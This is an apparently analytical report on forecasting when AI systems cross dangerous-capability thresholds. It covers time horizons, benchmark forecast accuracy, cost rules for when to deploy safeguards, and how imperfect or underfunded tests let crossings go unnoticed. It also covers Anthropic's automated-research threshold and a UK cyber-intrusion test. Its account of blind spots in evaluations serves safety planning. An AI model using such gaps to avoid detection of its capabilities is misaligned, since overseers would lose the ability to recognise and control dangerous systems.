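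A large part of the largest gap seems to come from the conversion between the ECI and METR's scale, not from any difference between benchmarks and real work. The ratios of 33 and 41 use ECI scores for the same models that the companies measured. Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. METR's standard model gave Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to about 4.4 hours by September, a sixth of Naam's figure. Using 4.4 hours would reduce the ratios of 133 and 177 to about 22 and 29.

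Companies may also measure task length differently from METR, which times skilled contractors who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code could do the same job much faster. If a company times its own employees, a task that METR counts as an hour long might count as 20 minutes, even though the AI's ability is the same.

Choosing 80% success also makes the comparison very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, because the request was unclear or the necessary information was missing. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics raised. Their effect is the same as that of faulty questions on a benchmark, since they put a ceiling on the success rate. The table takes METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes that a certain share of tasks of every length is impossible:

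| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| 10% | 8.2 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 5.1 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by less than half, but the 80% horizon falls by a factor of ten. A share of about 18% would be enough by itself to produce a 33-fold or 41-fold gap. Nobody has shown that the share is that high at either company, and models surely fail at messy work for other reasons too. But a comparison at 50% success would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

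Naam's claim about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Neither a constant share of impossible tasks nor a constant difference between employees and contractors can account for this. A constant share of impossible tasks multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged as long as the slope stays the same.

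As models improve, employees are likely to hand over harder and vaguer tasks, so a better model may succeed no more often than its predecessor did on easier ones. Alternatively, progress on tasks that a program can check may carry over only weakly to other tasks, which is how Naam reads the figures. To distinguish between these explanations, a company would have to give successive models the same sample of real tasks.

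## How did forecasts made with these methods turn out?

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would reach high scores on three benchmarks. Agents have since reached those scores on all three, so anyone can compare the forecast dates with the actual ones. A survey of 421 people that winter covered the same benchmarks. A year later, Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast for METR's time horizon.

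### Choosing a method by testing it on the past

Pimpale and colleagues first compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Two fit an S-curve that predicts the score directly from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The other four fit a straight line that predicts a model's general ability from its release date or training computation, then an S-curve that predicts the score from that ability.

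The forecasts used two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Elo ratings are also used to rank chess players. The other was the first principal component, the weighted average of several benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Each measure has the same role as latent ability in item response theory.

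The test used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, divided into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. Only frontier models counted towards the error.

| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error, from training computation | Typical error, from release date |
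|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo ratings | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The extra step helped forecasts that started from the release date, but the method that started from computation and went through Elo did worst of all. Each test had few frontier models, and some covered only two months, so a gap of one or two points between methods means little. Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

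They chose to forecast from release date through Elo, although this method came second, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating. Many frontier models lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component, and companies had stopped publishing how much computation they used.

Elo ratings measure which answers people prefer, which can differ from how well a model performs as an agent. GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October had nearly equal ratings, 1285 and 1284, but with the same simple tools, GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 33%. At the pace Pimpale and colleagues forecast for agents with simple tools, that difference equals seven to eight months of progress.

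### Three forecast dates and what happened

The forecasts came in two versions. For the low-elicitation version, the researchers ran 17 models with basic tools and a limit of 50 messages per task. For the high-elicitation version, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had built elaborate software around the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62% with high elicitation.

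The difference between high and low elicitation moved the forecast more than most of the statistical choices discussed so far. The forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026 with high elicitation and January 2028 with low elicitation. On Cybench the two dates were only six months apart, probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise scores on it. RE-Bench had no high-elicitation forecast because the only data were METR's results for eight models.

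The researchers fixed the ceilings in advance and took their 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples. They chose 90% arbitrarily as the mark of strong performance. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the human experts' reference solution. The table gives the high-elicitation dates for the first two benchmarks.

| Threshold | Central date | 95% interval | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 7 April 2026 |
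| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 5 February 2026 |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 18 November 2025 |

The SWE-bench forecast looks very accurate, but this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, about the same as the record at the end of 2025. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. That is a rise of 1.3 on the log-odds scale, which takes at least nine months on the forecast curve. If Anthropic had published the result in August, the forecast would have been five months too early. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong post, had been converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons but never published the work, because it had seemed clear that scores would level off well below 100%.

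The Cybench forecast was much too late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model solved 93% of the tasks on the first attempt. That result came ten months before the forecast's central date and about two months before its 95% interval began.

Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons and lack of time. If the model had failed the other three, it would have scored 86%, below the threshold, but there is no sign that those tasks were unusually hard. In April, Anthropic also found that it had marked some correct solutions as wrong. After fixing those errors and using a set of 35 tasks, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score and raises the score of Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, from 79% to 89%. The frontier may therefore have been one point below the threshold more than a year before the central date.

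Better tools can't explain most of this speed either. In the February results, which Anthropic produced with its own set-up, the first-attempt score rose from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models came out within about four months of one another, while the same rise in log-odds takes more than a year on the forecast curve.

In April 2026, TakeOverBench still listed a frontier score of 55% for Cybench, so anyone relying on the site would have missed the crossing. That month, Anthropic said Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models, because Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks in each of ten attempts.

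On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the model's release date as 18 November 2025, so the threshold was crossed at least a year before the central date. Another model may have crossed it slightly earlier. The crossing probably fell within the forecast interval, because the best agents scored roughly 0.66 in spring 2025, only just above the median human expert. But the interval spanned nearly eight years, so the crossing was likely to fall inside it, and a range that wide would have been of little use to anyone deciding when to prepare.

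Some of the RE-Bench error comes from elicitation. The highest score in Pimpale and colleagues' data was 0.51, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already set the record of 0.61 when testers kept the best of its 128 attempts at each task. Starting from 0.61 with the same growth rate would have moved the forecast four or five months earlier, removing about a third of the error. The Gemini result also covers only five of the seven tasks, so it isn't fully comparable with the earlier scores.

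### Forecasts from 421 people

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, most respondents were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were not a random sample of experts, and one might have expected them to overestimate progress.

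| Benchmark | Best score when people forecast | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

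Measured in time, the frontier at the end of 2025 was roughly three months behind Pimpale and colleagues' forecast curve on SWE-bench Verified, six months ahead on Cybench and 17 months ahead on RE-Bench. The Cybench lead is based on Claude Opus 4.5's score of 82% on 39 tasks. With Anthropic's corrected figure of 89%, it grows to about ten months.

Some of the survey's errors probably came from the starting scores given to respondents. The organisers listed the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% is a rise of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% would give 71%, which would remove almost half of the error.

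On SWE-bench Verified, many respondents started from a score of 72%, which was too high. It was o3's result with five attempts at each problem, but the survey's rules allowed only one, and the best score under that rule in December 2024 was 62%. Someone who expected a rise from 72% to 88% would have forecast 83% if they had started from 62% and expected the same gain in log-odds. That is close to the actual score of 80.9%. The high starting score can't fully explain the overestimate, since other respondents started from 55%.

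Epoch AI also looked at the reasons respondents wrote for their Cybench forecasts. Many argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny this would bring, but Anthropic published its scores until its models had solved nearly every task.

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but only because two large errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the record jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and later blamed the error partly on giving too much weight to o3.

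Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The ranges for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much less well calibrated. Only 58% contained the actual figure, which was about twice the median forecast.

### The forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

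The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings under the framework it had adopted in 2023. These questions address when a model will be dangerous more directly than any benchmark question does. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI went on to raise all three ratings to those levels. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

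A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For these three questions it is (0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to call the forecasters bad at this, but they did not do as well here as they did with benchmarks.

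The wording of the biological and chemical question seems to have misled forecasters. A model reached the high level if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many forecasters argued that models would not invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But meeting the second condition was enough, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met it.

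The answer to this question was uncertain for most of the year. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would not be able to settle the question. By the end of the year, the organisers had counted it as a yes. Unlike a benchmark forecast, which can be checked by running the test, this one also depended on how a company defined and applied its own categories.

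### A time-horizon forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey, made a forecast on 14 January 2026 of the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest reported by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra assumed that this would double twice in a year, to 20 hours, and added a little because recent growth looked faster.

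Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra's footnotes show how much the forecast had depended on which past years set the trend. All three of these start from five hours at the beginning of 2026:

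| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

All three are exponential curves fitted to METR's data, yet the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest. Cotra concluded that the previous year alone would have been a better guide than the previous seven. That was true in this case, but a single surprising model can greatly change a forecast based on a short window, which is how people drew the wrong conclusions about FrontierMath from o3.

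The year is not quite over, but the January median is already too low. On METR's new tasks, recent models have a time horizon of about a working week, around the top of Cotra's original range. If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since Claude Opus 4.6, it will reach about 96 hours by the end of December, close to the revised forecast. METR estimated most of the human times for its longest tasks, so the difference between 96 and 100 hours is meaningless.

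Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index needed no such revision. In January the best score was 154, the index was rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra expected 169 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 173. That puts the frontier about three months ahead of the old trend, a smaller surprise than the time horizon was over the same months.

Cotra also predicted when AI would manage ten tasks, and in August scored these predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had got perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was managing the tasks 30 to 50% faster than expected, but noted that tasks which are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

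### How much can so few outcomes show?

The results are weak evidence about whether fitting curves gives better forecasts than surveying people. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the fitted curves and the survey medians were within four points of each other, and both were wrong in the same direction. On RE-Bench the survey was far closer to the actual result, but its respondents were forecasting the best result from any set-up, while Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's lightly elicited scores.

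The forecasts' 95% intervals contained two of the three crossing dates. If the intervals were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of the three dates fell outside its interval, so a single miss is only mild evidence that the intervals were too narrow. The outcomes were not independent, though, because Anthropic's models made both the Cybench and the SWE-bench crossings, and a delay at Anthropic could have moved both dates.

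The forecasts may have been late because the data included few reasoning models, which were new when Pimpale and colleagues collected it. Two of the 17 models were o1 and o1-mini, and Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) mentions one leaderboard entry built on o1. But the researchers' own runs had no Cybench score for o1, and nearly all the other data predated reasoning models. Some of the researchers already suspected that this made their forecasts too conservative.

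Faster general progress would have made all three forecasts too low, but the SWE-bench forecast for January was too high. Differences in elicitation may explain this. By early 2025, teams had already nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SWE-bench score with better software, so later models had less to gain from it. Little such work had been done on Cybench, so the gains were still to come. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and two benchmarks are too few to test it.

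A forecaster's general outlook can also look like skill when there are so few questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. The three who published their names each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had predicted too much progress. Someone who expects fast progress on everything will get this pattern without knowing anything about the individual benchmarks.

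The backtest is still better evidence for choosing between methods, though it is limited. On the two percentage benchmarks, the typical error of the real forecasts was about 12 points, or 17 with the corrected Cybench score, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Some increase is expected because the real forecasts were made almost a year ahead. But a comparison would need nearly 40 independent outcomes per method to have even a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between a typical error of 9.5 points and one of 12.5, the figure for the release date alone.

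## How should a danger threshold be judged when the forecast is this uncertain?

Most forecasts report a middle date, from either the point fit or the median of the refits. Someone deciding when to put safeguards in place may need a different date, because the harm from acting a month too late rarely equals the harm from acting a month too early.

Suppose each month of lateness costs c_l and each month of earliness costs c_e. "Late" means that the frontier crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready. Now consider postponing the safeguards by one month. If the frontier has already crossed, the delay adds a month of lateness. If it hasn't, the delay saves a month of earliness. With p for the probability that the frontier has crossed, the delay costs p × c_l on average and saves (1 − p) × c_e. Waiting pays as long as the saving is larger, and the two are equal when

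p = c_e / (c_e + c_l)

The best date to act is therefore the one with probability p of a crossing before it. If acting late is as bad as acting early by the same amount of time, p is one half and the best date is the median. If acting late is nine times as bad, p is one tenth. The rule doesn't use the average crossing date, which doesn't exist when some slopes are close to zero.

In the earlier slope example, the frontier score was 50%, the threshold was 90%, and the frontier climbed 1.2 logits a year with a standard error of 0.4. The 10th percentile of the dates comes from the 90th percentile of the slopes, which is 1.71 logits a year. At that slope, the frontier reaches the threshold in 1.28 years, compared with a median of 1.83 years.

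Refits that never cross the threshold hardly change this date. If 30 of every 100 refits level off below it, the date still depends on the 10 earliest crossings among the other 70.

| Cost of a late month, in early months | Act when the chance of a crossing is | Date if all refits cross | Date if 30% never cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.83 years | 2.26 years |
| 3 | 25% | 1.49 years | 1.63 years |
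| 9 | 10% | 1.28 years | 1.35 years |
| 19 | 5% | 1.18 years | 1.23 years |

The median moves by five months and the 10th percentile by less than one month. Similarly, in the two-score example, widening the range of possible ceilings from 90–100% to 85–100% moves the median crossing of 90% from year 2.95 to year 3.36, but moves the 10th percentile only from year 2.64 to year 2.67, about ten days. A forecaster who acts on the 10th percentile can therefore mostly ignore the ceiling, which is the parameter that is hardest to estimate from early scores.

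The cost ratio is hard to estimate, but a rough figure is enough, because raising it from 3 to 19 moves the date by less than four months. The assumption that costs build up steadily is more doubtful. A missing safeguard may lead to no harm for a year and then a great deal in one day, although the rule still works if the chance of that day is about the same every month. The safeguards must be ready by the date, so if they take six months to build, work has to start at 0.78 years.

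### The fast tail

An early percentile depends on the fastest refits, and the bootstrap may produce too few of them. If the true standard error of the slope were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the 10th percentile would be 1.12 years and the median would not change. An underestimate of that size is quite possible, since resampling the residuals of the four virology records gave only about 70% of the standard error from the usual regression formula.

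A change of pace would cause a larger forecasting error. Every refit assumes a constant slope, so none allows for progress that speeds up after the last record. If the pace doubled tomorrow to 2.4 logits a year, the frontier would cross the threshold in 0.92 years, and someone who had planned for 1.28 would be more than four months late. The refits imply odds of about 1 in 740 for a slope that steep.

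Suppose the forecaster gives such a doubling a one-in-five chance, and so doubles the slope in a fifth of the refits. The median falls from 1.83 to 1.68 years, but the 10th percentile falls further, from 1.28 to 0.91. This early date is therefore sensitive to an acceleration, although a low ceiling has little effect on it.

The one-in-five figure is a guess, but accelerations do happen. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On Cybench, the frontier crossed 90% about two months before the start of the forecast's 95% interval. A forecaster who wants to act at the 10th percentile should therefore use judgment to extend the range toward earlier dates. Past records provide some evidence about how much the pace can change, while early scores provide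 almost none about the ceiling.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

Testers also have to notice when a model crosses the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how long that takes when tests are imperfect. Their model ranks dangers on a single scale, and a function r(y) describes how well the tests cover danger level y. Testers estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high. If the true level is y_t, the probability that the estimate is at most ŷ is

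F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

If r is constant, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing of a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−r(y_t − y*)). The estimate is too low by about 1/r on average.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. They compare strong testing with weak testing that has a quarter of the detection rate, and their results match detection rates of 2 and 0.5. Strong testers notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and weak testers after 1.5. Weak testers also have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

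The outcome gets much worse when testing becomes sparse just past the threshold. If both detection rates drop to 0.1 above level 6, the weak testers' chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41%, while the strong testers' chance is 9%. If the threshold lies above the point where testing becomes sparse, both groups can miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

METR's task suite was in roughly that position in May 2026, when TakeOverBench's threshold was 40 hours and only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. However, their model leaves out false alarms, which benchmarks can also produce. The virology test may have produced one when frontier models passed the expert average.

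*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates from METR's data that the cost of running a task roughly doubles each time the time a human needs to complete it doubles. The paper simulates what happens when testers run short of money and drop the hardest tasks first, since these are also the most expensive. The simulated AI models double their time horizon every seven months, following METR's original trend, and testers evaluate them every three months from 2025 to 2030. The danger threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about two weeks.

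The simulation compares two ways of scoring the results. One fits a logistic curve to successes and failures, as METR does, and uses it to estimate the time horizon. The other adds up the percentage of tasks solved at each level of difficulty, with more weight on harder levels. This second method resembles how developers usually track dangerous capabilities. With a nearly full budget, both methods detect the threshold crossing on time. After large budget cuts, the logistic estimate still detects it on time, but the weighted percentage detects it late or never.

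This is because a fitted curve can put a model's time horizon beyond the longest task in the test, while a percentage score only covers the tasks in the test. But the simulation also favors curve fitting, because its simulated models follow a logistic curve exactly and all share the same slope, unlike real models. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable analyses of the same data gave horizons from 5.3 to 12 hours.

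Bova defines a full evaluation as one whose tasks range from a 90% to a 10% chance of success for the model. On METR's standard curve, a task that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 10% chance of completing would take a person about 470 hours. METR's longest tasks took about 30 hours, so by this standard the budget was too small long before it was cut.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A developer can judge whether a danger threshold has been crossed without using a benchmark score, as Anthropic does for automated AI research. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, or be expected to double, with automation as a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the pace has doubled when one year brings the gains that would otherwise have taken two.

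Employees' reports of working faster are poor evidence that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew partly on a survey about how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Researchers can also become much faster without doubling the pace of progress, because progress depends on computing power too. In a simple model from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the pace doubles only when AI makes research labour about four to nine times as productive.

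METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

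Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is well below the interval, so the choice of analysis adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. When the data included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR thinks this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Allowing for all this, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

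A ratio of two slopes also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the index. As with the ECI, whether it does depends on the formula used to calculate the index.

People who saw only released models had less reason to suspect a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models' scores could be read as a steady trend with one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading untenable. Forecasters who work from public scores get such evidence late on every benchmark.

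METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The ratio is estimated at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Read as a rough probability distribution, that gives about a 40% chance that the ratio has reached 2. Someone who thinks acting too early and acting too late are equally bad would wait a little longer, until the chance reaches 50%, while someone who thinks acting too late is nine times as bad should have acted at 10%.

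The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report was about whether the acceleration was above or below a factor of 2, but the probability that the threshold was crossed is almost the same whether the best estimate is 1.97 or 2.03. The public version put the acceleration below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against this.

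Anthropic's position changed over 15 days in the prospectus it filed with US regulators. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it reported, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared in the prospectus that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

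The cost rule recommends acting on expectations when acting late would do a lot of harm, and benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Even so, the declaration may have been late. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic crossed it by 15 July, the declaration came almost four months later. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months did before.

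Outsiders can't check a judgment based on a company's expectations. Anthropic kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the filing omits which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when. A benchmark forecast at least relies on published scores, so a critic can refit the curve and argue about the ceiling.

An early declaration also helps only if it leads to safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep closer records of critical AI development work, use AI to monitor staff and AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and systematically test whether its models behave as intended. According to the filing, the company is still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

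### A test network that left no curve to extend

In cybersecurity, frontier models went from always failing a test to always passing it too quickly for anyone to fit a curve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

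The two models succeeded in 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Experts had spent five months building the network. AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for the test, so the results show the models' abilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

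The scores in order of model generation are 0%, 100% and 100%. On the log-odds scale, 0% is minus infinity and 100% is plus infinity, so no straight line can pass through them. If we fit a logistic curve directly to the scores, any sufficiently steep curve with a midpoint between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits equally well. Before the Astra models, the data contained only failures, which were as consistent with a crossing next month as with one in ten years. "Never beaten" also rested on little evidence, since AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as new and covers only these three models.

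Part of the abruptness comes from scoring a long task as a single pass or fail. Suppose an invented task has 20 steps and a model must complete them all. At an 80% chance of success per step, it finishes about 1% of the time. At 90% it finishes 12% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. The average number of steps completed before the first failure rises from about 4 to 8 as the success rate per step goes from 80% to 90%, long before the pass rate looks alarming. Counting steps therefore shows progress more gradually, but someone must still judge how many completed steps indicate danger.

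### Forecasts, harder tests and safety margins

A fresh, harder test gives direct evidence about current models without assuming a ceiling, but it can be out of date by the time it is ready. If cyber ability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon recently has, models would become 2.6 times as capable during the five months that Zero Energy took to build. A test meant to stay useful for a year after that would have to be about 26 times as hard as the tasks models could manage when the work began. Short-range forecasts can help testers decide how hard to make the next test, and they depend much less on the assumed ceiling than forecasts of a distant crossing do.

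Developers can instead act at a score below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, testers run the benchmark every three months, and safeguards take another three months to put in place. The frontier score may then rise for six months before the safeguards are ready. At the fast pace of 1.71 logits a year from the slope example, it would gain 0.86 logits in that time, so developers should act at 79%. If the pace might reach 2.4 logits a year, they should act at 73%.

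Such a margin has to cover the largest plausible jump between two models as well as the average pace of progress. In Anthropic's original Cybench results, the score rose from 60% to 79% with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then to 93% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A trigger at 79% would have given about ten weeks' warning of the 90% crossing, less than the three months the safeguards needed. Lowering the trigger to 73% would have made no difference, because Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach either score. Only a trigger at 60% or below would have given enough time.

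Wide margins and early percentiles both lead to false alarms, and a good test is the best way to justify waiting. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and the developer acts once that chance reaches 10%. The developer runs a test that flags 90% of models past the threshold and none below it, and the test doesn't flag the new model. The chance that the model has crossed falls to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or 4%, which is below 10%, so the developer can wait.

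If the test misses 40% of dangerous models, as weak testing did in Bova and colleagues' example, a model that fails it still has a 15% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should act anyway. OpenAI took a similar position in August, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, weeks before it had the evidence to confirm that level. Even when a model fails a good test, the developer is justified in waiting only until the next model arrives. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.
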